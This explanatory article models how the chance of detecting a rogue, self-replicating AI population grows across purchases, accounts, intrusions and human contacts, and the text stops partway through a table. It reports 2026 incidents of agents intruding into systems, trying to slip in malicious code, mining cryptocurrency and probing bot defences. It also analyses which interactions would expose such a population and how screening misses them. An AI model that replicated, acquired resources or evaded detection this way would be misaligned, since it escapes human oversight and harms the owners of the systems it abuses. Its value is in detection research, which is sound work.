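# How the chance of detecting a rogue AI population grows with each purchase, account, intrusion and human contact

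## What counts as an interaction and what counts as detection

A rogue AI population is a group of copies of an AI system that run and gain resources outside the control of any developer or operator. AI safety researchers have discussed the idea for years under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". They picture an AI agent (a model with a goal and the tools to act on it) that acquires money and computers, starts more copies of itself on those computers, and adjusts when something goes wrong. Such a population would have no owner to switch it off or pay its bills.

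A rogue AI population has to get whatever it needs from people and organisations that keep records and sometimes look at them. Each interaction carries some risk that somebody notices. The risk from any one purchase may be tiny, but a growing population makes many purchases. Whether it could become large before anyone knew it was there depends on how these small risks add up. An analyst can estimate that, at least roughly, after deciding what counts as an interaction and what counts as detection.

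### Why the copies have to deal with outsiders

A copy needs hardware to run on. A data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) filled five terabytes would need at least eight of those servers. Smaller models need far less, and some run on a home computer, but they are also less capable. The population must either pay the hardware's owner or use it without permission. If it pays, each copy has to earn at least as much per hour as its hardware costs, and any surplus can go towards the next copy. Holding money and renting hardware both require accounts, and opening one account usually requires another, even if it is only an email account.

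An interaction is a single dealing with an outside party or system that could leave a noticeable trace. There are four kinds. A purchase leaves a record with the seller and the payment company, and either may check it for fraud. Creating an account leaves sign-up details and then a history of use. An intrusion, which is unauthorised entry into a computer system, leaves logs. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for example, the company reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous agent, according to the security firm Bitsight. A human contact leaves a memory with a person who can grow suspicious and tell somebody.

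Agents have left traces like these in real tests. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, let agents with internet access attempt cybersecurity tasks. Scientific American reports that one agent tried to get the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. Agents in those tests also left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse and an investigator could presumably find.

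Work that a copy does inside a machine it already controls is not an interaction, as long as nobody outside can see it. Other activity can be counted in different ways. A thousand scam emails could be one interaction, with a single detection probability for the whole batch, or a thousand, with a probability for each email. For a server rented by the month, it makes more sense to count every payment, because each one gives the seller another chance to check the account.

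### Two intuitions about growth

Many people who think about this start from the hunch that a rogue AI population becomes easier to detect as it grows. Each copy adds labour, and a population with more labour does more that others can see, which makes it easier to shut down. On this view, the population would live at the edges of human society and spend much of its effort countering people's attempts to find it. Once it was spending large sums, it would also have to evade the police and satisfy the ordinary curiosity of banks and business partners.

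John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News (September 2026) that the most capable current models could not spread because they need massive data centres, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This scarcity also bears on detection, because it leaves few places to watch. The owners of those places have a motive to watch them, since they could have sold any processor time that is stolen.

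The opposite hunch is that exposure is too rare, or too rarely leads to action, to matter. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes an AI system that has moved onto hardware its developer does not control. Nobody turns it off, because it pays for the service or because "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, takes a similar view in its analysis of rogue replication. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying at scale.

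Anthropic has raised a version of the worry that Thickstun's point about data centres doesn't address. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that the company's researchers think small models may be only months away from spreading across insecure devices and forming botnets (networks of hijacked machines) that grow slowly and are hard to shut down. The owner of an infected router is much less likely to notice than the owner of a data centre, but internet providers can also look for infections. Anthropic suggests that providers tell affected customers and restrict their connections until they deal with the infection, an approach that worked well against Mirai, a botnet of household devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016.

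The two camps disagree most directly about whether a population could buy its computing power, which AI safety researchers have been arguing about since 2024. Those who expect growth to expose a population accept that its crimes would be hard to stop, but they think it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. The other camp replies that processors fit for AI work, from gaming cards to data-centre chips, are already scattered around the world and nobody tracks them. Some rental firms ask their customers very little, and if one group of countries cracked down, others might keep laxer rules.

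That reply is stronger against some claims than others. The people who make it concede that governments could shut rogue copies out of most of the chip supply, and that the restrictions would tighten as manufacturers took more care over where new chips went. They claim only that finding and shutting down every last copy might be very difficult, not that a population could hold even a twentieth of the world's AI processors. The argument from growth is mainly about a population big enough to spend a lot of money. Both can be true, because a few copies may survive for a long time in a world where a large population would not.

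It is still unclear how large a rogue AI population can grow before it can no longer hide. Growth raises the number of interactions, which favours the first camp, but the second camp may be right for a long while if each interaction carries a small enough chance of exposure. Settling the question requires numbers, which are useful only if both camps mean the same thing by exposure, and they often don't.

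### Five events that all go by the name of detection

Suppose a payment company's fraud team blocks a card that a rogue copy was using. Has anyone detected the population? The team has certainly caught something. It may also close the case that afternoon and never think of it again. People run together at least five events here:

1. Somebody, or some monitoring software, notices an anomaly, such as an odd payment or a strange login.
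2. Somebody recognises the anomaly as the work of a rogue AI.
3. Somebody links it to other copies, and so learns that there is a population.
4. Somebody attributes the copies to a source: which model they are and where they got loose.
5. Somebody acts effectively against the population, which takes more than closing one account.

People can notice an AI agent's activity without recognising that an agent is behind it, even when they know one is running on their machines. A team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training an agent called ROME when the team's monitoring flagged a burst of security violations on the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. As PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) retells it, the team treated the alerts as a conventional security incident and found that its own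 agent was responsible only after looking deeper. A hosting company that didn't know about the agent would have had much less reason to suspect one.

Ordinary crime makes recognition harder. Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, points out that cybercrime already does trillions of dollars of damage a year and that the world treats this as a fact of life. An intrusion by a rogue copy would appear among the same alerts as any other intrusion. Full recognition means understanding that no operator is in control. Finding that software made a purchase or sent a message is not enough, because many AI agents now do these things with their operators' permission.

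The events don't have to happen in the order listed. In October 2026 an informal group of researchers called Swarmchasers published findings about a fleet of AI agents running on the cloud platform of Tencent, another Chinese technology company. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, the agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use, and had been probing protected systems to get around a map service's defences against bots. Swarmchasers had identified the activity as the work of AI and linked the agents as a fleet before Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models. Action can also come early in a weak form, as when a fraud team blocks a card but does nothing against the AI population using it.

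An invented case with illustrative numbers shows how much the choice of event matters. A rogue population starts with 10 copies and doubles every 30 days.

| Event | What happens in the invented case | Day | Copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A payment company flags a server rental as probable card fraud | 30 | 20 |
| Recognised | An engineer at the hosting firm reads the logs and realises that an AI agent with no operator rented the server | 90 | 80 |
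| Linked | The firm finds the same pattern in other customers' accounts | 120 | 160 |
| Attributed | A developer confirms that the copies run its model | 150 | 320 |
| Acted on | Hosting firms in several countries shut the accounts down together | 180 | 640 |

How large was the population when somebody detected it? Twenty copies is a correct answer and so is 640.

The definition of detection changes the probabilities just as much. Suppose that by day 90 the population in this case had been through 2,500 interactions, and that outsiders had noticed something odd about 50 of them but filed 49 of those as everyday fraud or spam. That means outsiders noticed 2% of the interactions, but only 0.04% led to recognition. An analyst who took the 2% from a fraud team's statistics and used it as the chance of recognition would overestimate that chance by a factor of fifty and conclude that the population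 could hardly have lasted a month.

Which event should count as detection depends on what the estimate is for. A government that wants to know how much warning it would get should use recognition, or perhaps linking, since a single stray copy is a different sort of emergency from several hundred. An estimate of whether the population can be stopped should count only action.

### What anyone has found so far

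As far as public reporting up to late November 2026 shows, nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI population. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a survey of the year's incidents, describes none. The closest it comes is a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the machines belonged to OpenAI, and the agents didn't need to earn money to keep running.

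Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts rogue AI activity into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments. Full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, he writes, though perhaps not far off. A rogue AI population falls under full escape. The outside experts whom Engadget asked about self-replicating models also placed them in the near future.

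The agents that made the news in 2026 differ from a rogue AI population because developers and evaluators started them and supplied their hardware, and because they were mostly pursuing tasks that people had set, though in ways those people had not intended. Some researchers think "rogue" is the wrong word for that. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what they were trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax.

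Official terms also cover much more than rogue populations. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, defined a "control incident" in October as a significant uninstructed action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight. A single agent running on its operator's own server can meet that definition.

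Incident counts are therefore weak evidence about rogue populations. According to the Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. One of the newspaper's examples is an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This involved no outside party, so it did not even count as an interaction under the definition above.

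The cases in which the 2026 agents dealt with outsiders are useful evidence about the traces agents leave. Scientific American reports that AISI recorded 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and that 17 of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. But AISI had switched on the internet access itself and could examine what its agents did, so these results are weak evidence of whether a stranger would have spotted the actions. The Tencent case is better evidence because the people who found the fleet had no privileged access to it. Swarmchasers think there are probably "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". They may be right, but nobody can count undiscovered fleets. Similarly, the fact that nobody has found a self-sustaining population is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have found one by now if it existed.

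## Combining independent chances of exposure

The chance that somebody would have found a rogue AI population by now depends on how many interactions it has had and how likely each one was to expose it. The simplest way to combine the two is to treat the interactions as independent, like throws of a die. Real interactions aren't independent, partly because copies of one model share habits, but the simple case gives an analyst a baseline.

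### The baseline formula

Call the per-interaction probability p. An interaction passes without detection with probability 1 − p. If interactions are independent, two in a row pass with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the survival probability after n of them is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative detection probability is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in a thousand. After 1,000 interactions the cumulative detection probability is 63%, although many people expect 100% because a thousand chances of one in a thousand add up to one. That sum is the average number of detections. Some populations with this history would be detected two or three times, and 37% would not be detected at all.

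When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the formula becomes

1 − e^(−np)

In this approximation, the risk depends only on the product np. Ten thousand interactions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of detection, carry practically the same risk as a hundred with a 1 in 100 chance each. The approximation is less accurate when p is large (for five interactions at p = 0.2, it gives 63%, while the exact formula gives 67%), but the difference is negligible when p is small.

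If each interaction has a chance p of leading to detection, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 0.69/p interactions and 95% after about 3/p. When p is one in a thousand, that means about 690 and 3,000 interactions. In the invented case of the payment company and the hosting firm, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 35 interactions if detection means noticing (2% per interaction), and after more than 1,700 if it means recognition (0.04%).

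A real population would mix purchases, accounts, intrusions and human contacts, each with its own p. The population must get through all of them to stay undetected, so the separate survival probabilities multiply. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the analyst can sum n times p over every kind of event to get the expected number of detections, H. The cumulative detection probability is then 1 − e^(−H). H can exceed one because it is not a probability.

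### A running example

Suppose that setting up one new copy takes 30 interactions, and that detection means recognition. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Kind of interaction | Number per new copy | p for each | Expected detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Account creation | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.0010 |
| Intrusion | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Human contact | 4 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
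| Total | 30 | | 0.0020 |

One copy therefore brings 0.002 expected detections, which is a 0.2% chance of exposure. A hundred copies bring 0.2 expected detections, so the chance is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. A thousand bring 2, so the chance is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. The chance reaches 50% at about 350 copies. These figures cover only starting each copy. Upkeep, such as renting servers for another month, would increase them.

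The intrusion is the riskiest single interaction in this example, six times as likely to lead to recognition as opening an account. But each copy needs twenty accounts, so the accounts together contribute half of the expected detections and the intrusion only 15%.

### Why "compounding" misleads

In the baseline, each further interaction adds less to the cumulative detection probability than the one before, unlike compound interest, where each year's gain is larger than the last. The chance that interaction number n brings the first detection is p(1 − p)^(n−1), which shrinks as n grows because the population is less likely to have survived undetected until then. In the illustrative example, the first hundred copies add 18 percentage points to the cumulative probability, while the hundred that take the population from 900 to 1,000 add only three.

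Later copies add little to the total chance of detection because in 83% of possible histories detection has already happened by the time the population reaches 900 copies. But a population that reaches 900 undetected still faces an 18% chance of detection over its next hundred copies, the same as over its first hundred. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, compares this kind of growth to the chance of throwing a six with more and more dice, which approaches one but never reaches it.

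The cumulative probability of exposure can still grow faster over time, but only if interactions become more frequent. If the illustrative population sets up 10 copies every month, the first month adds two points to the probability and every later month adds slightly less. If it sets up 10 copies in the first month, then 20, 40 and 80, the months add about 2, 4, 7 and 13 points. Even if the doubling continues, the seventh month adds fewer points than the sixth, because the total is approaching 100%.

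*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, applies the baseline formula to AI agents that act for a financial firm. If h is the chance that one step of an agent's work is harmful and T is the number of steps before a human review, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The paper makes the mistake of saying that doubling T "raises the probability of at least one harmful action super-linearly at small h".

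Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps less than doubles the probability, although their wording implies the probability would more than double. If the probability after T steps is P, the probability after 2T steps is P(2 − P), which is less than 2P. Their simulation has 12 steps and, in normal conditions, a 0.4% chance of financial harm at each. That gives a 4.7% chance of harm over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Under attack, the simulated chance per step rises to 18%, which gives 91% over 12 steps and 99% over 24.

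When h is small, the relation is close to a straight line, and the formula never gives faster growth than that. The claim of super-linear growth could be right if, for example, h rises the longer an agent runs without review, but then constant h is the wrong model. The broader point that longer unsupervised runs carry more risk still holds. An analyst who applied the super-linear claim to a rogue AI population would expect a surge in exposure that, with constant h, could come only from growth in the number of interactions.

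### Grimes's model of leaking conspiracies

The best-known attempt to quantify cumulative exposure is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which estimates how long a large human conspiracy could stay secret if any member might leak it. Grimes wanted to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. His p is the chance that one member exposes the conspiracy in one year, whether by blowing the whistle or by a slip. His rates don't carry over to AI copies because he left out discovery by outsiders, which is the main danger to a rogue AI population, but his methods for estimating and combining such rates are still instructive.

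The model has two steps. With N members, the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a leak in that year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and writes the chance of exposure within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from three conspiracies that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

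| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

This is roughly the even-odds rule in reverse. PRISM involved 30,000 people for six years, or 180,000 person-years, and dividing 0.69 by 180,000 gives about four in a million per person-year.

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates to calculate that a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 3.68 years. But Ross used the same method in *Can You Keep a Secret?* and calculated that a conspiracy of 100 people would take about 7,300 years to reach 95%.

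The second step is flawed because it uses φ, a probability that can't exceed one, where the formula should use the expected number of leaks, which can. That number is roughly N times p. The two are nearly equal for small conspiracies, but for the moon landing Np is about 1.7 leaks a year while φ is only 0.81. With Np in the formula, the hoax would reach a 95% chance of exposure in about 1.8 years instead of 3.68. Grimes's result also depends on the unit of time, and falls to 1.9 years if the same risk is spread over months instead of years.

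The flaw doesn't weaken Grimes's argument, because it makes conspiracies look more durable than his own p implies. It would do more harm in an estimate of when a rogue AI population is likely to be exposed. For the thousand illustrative copies, using 1 − e^(−2) in place of the 2 expected detections lowers the calculated chance of exposure from 86% to 58%. An analyst should add up expected detections and convert the total to a probability once, at the end.

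### The published correction

A different error forced a correction to the paper. Grimes had also modelled conspiracies whose members die off, and some of his curves for the cumulative chance of exposure rose and then fell. One, for 5,000 conspirators, peaked at 38% after 29 years. A cumulative probability can't fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. Three days after publication, the reader nmrqip (2016) pointed this out on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, comparing the falling curves to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life.

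Grimes had put the membership at the end of the period into a formula that is valid only for constant membership. His *Correction* (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk year by year using each year's membership. All the curves then rise, as they should. He reported that the paper's conclusions stood, because he had assumed constant membership for the conspiracies he set out to test.

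For a growing population, the same error would instead overstate the expected detections. Suppose a population doubles every month, from 10 copies to 640 over six months, and each copy brings the same exposure for every month it runs. Multiplying the final 640 copies by six months gives 3,840 copy-months, while adding up the copy-months as the population grows gives about 910. The shortcut therefore overstates the expected detections more than fourfold.

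### The bias in exposed cases

The more damaging objection to Grimes comes from Hagen (2022), who argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes drew his rate from conspiracies that were exposed, while nobody can know how many never were. If 1,000 conspiracies each had a 1% chance of exposure every year, about 260 would be exposed within 30 years, half of them in the first 14. A researcher who saw only those 260 might take 14 years as the time by which any conspiracy has an even chance of exposure. That implies a yearly chance of about 5%, five times the true figure, because the data leave out the 740 conspiracies that stayed secret.

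Grimes conceded that his method might overestimate p, but he thought he had more than offset this by deliberately counting far too many people, which lowers p. For PRISM, he counted the whole staff of the NSA, while Robbins suggests that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If only 300 people knew, p for that case would be a hundred times higher. Robbins also thinks people leak more often than Grimes's rate implies.

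One error raises p and another lowers it, and nobody knows which error is larger. Three cases are too few to tell, particularly when the highest of the three rates is about 60 times the lowest. The FBI rate alone changes by a factor of more than ten depending on whether the period is counted from 1992, when the bureau had internal warnings, or from 1932, when its laboratory opened.

Hagen also doubts that the cases belong together. Researchers on the Tuskegee experiment published their work in medical journals, while Snowden took extraordinary personal risks to reveal a closely held programme. He also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three worked inside the institutions concerned, but the number of employees in a position to discover a secret may have little to do with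 the size of the institution. An analyst of rogue AI populations faces the same difficulty, because the known cases are the ones somebody caught and the right number to divide by is uncertain.

### Four assumptions and the signs that they fail

If p is constant, as the baseline assumes, detections plotted against the number of interactions of one kind should follow a roughly straight line. A line that steepens means p is rising, perhaps because defenders have learned what to look for, and a line that flattens means p is falling. The plot has to use interactions rather than dates, or growth in activity will look like a change in p. Nagaraj and Lee expect difficulty estimating such probabilities even for agents with an owner, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past rates useless. Variation within one kind of interaction is less of a problem. If some purchases are riskier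 than others, the average p still gives the right H, provided the mix stays the same.

Detections that come in clumps are not independent. Imagine 100 batches of 1,000 interactions, with an average of one detection per batch. If the detections are independent, about 37 batches should have none, 37 should have one, and the rest should have two or more. Suppose instead that 90 batches have none and the other ten have ten each. The average is the same, but a batch now has a 90% chance of escaping detection instead of 37%. Shared causes, such as one habit that gives away many copies at once, produce this kind of clumping, which the average alone doesn't show.

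A count is complete only if it includes every interaction that could lead to detection. One warning sign of an incomplete count is poor overlap between records. If a hosting firm and a payment company each list the accounts of one population, and few of the accounts that should be on both lists are, many more are probably on neither. Another warning sign is a detection through a channel that nobody had thought to count. Missing interactions make H too low if p comes from another source, but they make p too high if the analyst calculates it by dividing detections by recorded interactions. Hagen made a similar complaint about conspiracies.

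The last assumption is that detection means the same thing throughout the sum. Mixed definitions usually produce rates for similar interactions that differ by a factor of ten or more between organisations, but converge once somebody recodes the cases under a single definition.

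## Putting a probability on purchases, accounts, intrusions and human contacts

The probability of detection per interaction is the number of interactions that led to detection divided by the total number of that kind, including those that nobody noticed. Companies publish many counts of detections, but totals are much scarcer because a firm that fails to spot a fake customer counts that customer as a real one.

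Most of the available rates also describe noticing an interaction, which falls far short of recognising that a rogue AI is behind it. To estimate the chance of recognition, an analyst has to multiply the chance that somebody notices the interaction by the chance that they then recognise the AI. Fraud and security teams have some idea of the first number, but the second is unknown because nobody has yet confirmed a rogue AI population.

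### Purchases

When a copy rents a server, the hosting firm sees a name, a payment method and an order, and later how heavily the customer uses the server. The payment company sees the card and can compare the charge with the card's history. If the card is stolen, its owner may spot the charge on a statement. Each sees part of the transaction, and none has an obvious reason to suspect a rogue AI.

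Identity checks at cloud providers matter a great deal to the dispute over whether governments could stop a rogue population from buying computing power. But a rule requiring these checks doesn't show how often they catch a false identity. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, includes billing anomalies and patterns in the buying of computing power among the useful clues, but gives no rate for either. The probability of detection per purchase therefore has to be a guess.

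An analyst can at least break the guess for p, the chance that a purchase leads to recognition, into steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosting firm's automated checks flag 2% of the population's orders, that staff review one in ten flagged orders, and that one in twenty reviews leads somebody to realise that an AI agent with no operator placed the order. Then p is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, the figure used in the running example.

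A hosting firm's records show how many orders its checks flag and how many of those its staff look at, although both numbers describe ordinary customers and ordinary fraudsters. The firm has no record of staff recognising a rogue AI. If staff would recognise one in only one look in two hundred, p would be ten times lower, but the firm's records would be the same.

The value of p also varies between purchases. A firm is likely to check a new customer more carefully than one who has already made six monthly payments. A fast-growing population makes relatively more first payments than a stable one, so its average p for purchases is probably higher.

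### Accounts

A platform sees the details a new user enters, where the connection comes from and what the account does afterwards. Other users see the profile and messages, and can report them. Facebook's figures are particularly useful because the company counts the fake accounts it has caught and also estimates how many it has missed.

Schultz (2019), then Facebook's vice-president of analytics, explained in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* that the company catches fake accounts at three stages. It blocks some attempts before an account exists, for instance by refusing all traffic from certain internet addresses. It removes other accounts at sign-up, usually within minutes. The rest get onto the platform, often because they show no sign of being fake at first, and Facebook removes them if they start to misbehave or if users report them.

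Of the accounts Facebook removed, it found over 99% before any user reported them, according to Schultz. *Proactive rate* (2023), from Facebook's parent company Meta, defines this figure as the number of fake accounts the company found and disabled before users reported them, divided by all the accounts it disabled for being fake. The figure doesn't measure the chance of catching a fake account, because it leaves out fake accounts that nobody found.

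If a platform removes a million fake accounts, 990,000 of them before any user complains, it publishes a rate of 99%, the share of removed accounts that it found before users did. That rate would be the same whether the million were all the fake accounts on the platform or only a tenth of them, with another nine million remaining.

Meta concedes that its rate doesn't reflect the violations it failed to detect. The rate can also rise while detection stays the same. Meta gives the example of an attack in which spammers share 10 million posts containing one malicious link, and Meta finds the link before any user reports it. The rate would also reach 100% if users stopped reporting anything.

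Other figures have the same gap. LinkedIn claimed that its automated defences blocked 96% of fake accounts in the second half of 2021, but Social Media Today pointed out that a platform can count only what its systems detect. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Placing an ad is a purchase, but this figure doesn't supply the missing detection rate for purchases, because nobody knows how many scam ads finished running without anyone objecting.

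Schultz recommends looking instead at prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under a European code on disinformation, gives both figures for Facebook worldwide. Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth.

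These numbers allow a rough estimate of the share caught. If Facebook had about two billion daily users, 5% is 100 million fake accounts active on an ordinary day. Facebook removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter, which suggests it caught about 92% of those it faced. The same calculation for the third quarter gives 90%.

Several things could change that estimate. Some of the 100 million survivors may be years old, so they are not all misses from one quarter, but the count omits fake accounts that were idle on the day. The survivors also include harmless mistakes, such as a profile set up for a pet. The removals leave out attempts that Facebook blocked before an account existed. Schultz put these at millions a day in 2019 and said the company couldn't count them properly, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still excludes them.

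Clumsy bulk attacks distort the figure even more. Schultz describes a spammer who tries to create a million accounts quickly from one internet address, which is easy to spot and can dominate a quarter's total. If a billion of the 1.1 billion removals came from attacks like that, the remaining fakes would be 100 million removed and 100 million surviving, so the chance of catching a less obvious fake would be about 50%. Nobody outside Meta can say what the real split is, but the totals swing in a way that suggests bulk attacks. Meta acted against a billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025 and 687 million in the second.

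Removing an account also falls far short of recognising that a rogue AI runs it. Facebook acted against roughly 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, too many for staff to investigate each one. If the chance of removal is 90%, the running example's figure of 0.00005 per account means that one removal in 18,000 leads somebody to recognise a rogue AI. That rate may well be too high for a social network, but it may be too low for a hosting firm with a few hundred new customers a week, whose staff might wonder about each account they close.

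### Intrusions

Intrusions have the best data, because defenders can stage them. Several security firms sell software that runs harmless imitations of known attacks against a customer's systems and records what the defences do. The tester knows about every attack, so the results include those that nobody noticed. SafeBreach's *State of the Breach Report* (2026), for example, classifies every simulated attack as prevented, detected or missed.

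*Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that another such firm, Picus Security, ran more than 338 million simulated attacks in its customers' systems between January and June 2026. The systems logged 58% of the attacks and raised an alert for 14%. A year earlier, Picus Security reported that systems had logged 54% and raised alerts for the same 14%. That earlier report covered over 160 million simulations (Help Net Security, *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*).

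The better starting point for the chance that somebody notices is 14%, and even that assumes a person reads the alert and takes it seriously. A log entry may go unread until an investigator comes back to it later, so 58% is roughly the most that anyone could reconstruct from the records.

Defences can also block an attack without anyone noticing it. They stopped 69% of the simulated attacks in 2026. If that figure covers the same attacks as the alert figure, at least 55% of these attacks failed without raising an alert. A rogue copy that met such defences would be shut out of that system, but the system's operators might never learn of the attempt.

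Underhill reports that defences stopped about 90% of one conspicuous type of activity inside a network but only about 10% of attempts to look around and gather data. Alert rates probably vary similarly, so an analyst who expects a population to engage in mostly one type of activity shouldn't rely on the 14% average.

A simulated attack also tests a particular technique, while a real intrusion involves many actions, such as the 17,000 recorded at Hugging Face. If an intrusion took ten steps and each had an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 78%. The steps aren't independent, though, since a customer whose alerts don't work will miss all ten. The chance of detecting a whole intrusion is probably between 14% and 78%.

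Picus sells these tests, so it benefits commercially from bad results. Its customers care enough about security to pay for simulations, so the average organisation may well do worse. The tests also imitate known techniques, so they don't show how defenders would fare against unfamiliar ones.

Records of real break-ins show who discovered them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The victim organisation was the first to detect the malicious activity in 52% of cases. An outside party told it in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. (The match with Picus's alert rate is a coincidence.) Attackers announce themselves mainly to demand a ransom. Excluding the cases in which the attacker told the victim, organisations made about 60% of the discoveries and outsiders about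 40%.

These percentages are useful for deciding which observers to count, because an estimate that included only the victim's own security team would leave out two discoveries in five. But they can't be used to estimate the chance of discovery, because Mandiant's cases, like the conspiracies that Grimes used, are only the ones that came to light. The same is true of Mandiant's median dwell time, the time between a break-in and its detection, which rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

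In the running example, an intrusion has a 0.0003 chance of being recognized as the work of a rogue AI. If an intrusion has a 14% chance of raising an alert, about one alert in 470 leads somebody to conclude that a rogue AI was responsible. Responders who examine an intruder's actions closely might recognize a rogue AI much more often, but most alerts never get that kind of attention.

### Human contacts

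A person who deals with a rogue copy might notice an odd reply, an inconsistent story or a refusal to meet. The closest human parallel with published figures is North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs abroad under false identities. Recruiters, interviewers and colleagues deal with these workers, sometimes for months, and any of them could become suspicious.

Amazon has stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining the company since April 2024 and discovered one who had got in, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*. The share that Amazon's screening caught depends on how many others work there undetected. It is 99.9% if there are none, 98.8% if there are 20, and half if there are 1,800. Some of the rejected applicants may also have been innocent, since Amazon describes them only as suspected.

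Much of this screening isn't human contact. According to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, Amazon uses an AI model to look for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies across applications and inconsistencies in location, and people then verify what the model finds. An application that fails at this stage is more like a blocked account than a conversation. Amazon also says attempts rose by 27% a quarter in 2025, but a count of intercepted applicants would also rise if the screening improved.

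The workers who get hired are better evidence about human contact, and they suggest that people are easy to satisfy. According to Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026), these workers pass interviews, and some are among their employers' top performers. Nisos investigates employment fraud commercially, and a suspected North Korean worker applied there too. A manager who is pleased with somebody's work has little reason to ask who is doing it. Mandiant thinks that such cases, along with espionage, probably explain why more of the incidents it investigated in 2025 had lasted between a week and six months.

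None of this gives a rate per contact, but an analyst can derive one from an assumed rate per worker. Suppose a false worker has an even chance of exposure within six months and deals with colleagues 400 times in that period. By the even-odds rule, each contact has a chance of about 0.69/400, or 0.17%, of exposing the worker. A seller who exchanges two emails with a rogue copy learns much less about it than a colleague learns about a false worker over months of meetings, so the copy's chance of exposure per contact should be lower. But people may be quicker to suspect an AI than a false name, and the North Korean cases can't show whether they are, because those workers are human.

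### Which traces outsiders can see

Hosting firms, platforms and employers have their own records, but an outside researcher has only public information. Bollinger and colleagues examined how far open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and digital investigation. From this they listed 12 observable traces and graded each for feasibility (how practical it is to monitor) and detection value.

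Five of the traces relate to how a rogue AI population would interact with the outside world. Matching these traces to kinds of interaction was not part of the original grading.

| Trace | Kinds of interaction | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected connections, or a system copying itself across infrastructure | Purchase, intrusion | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
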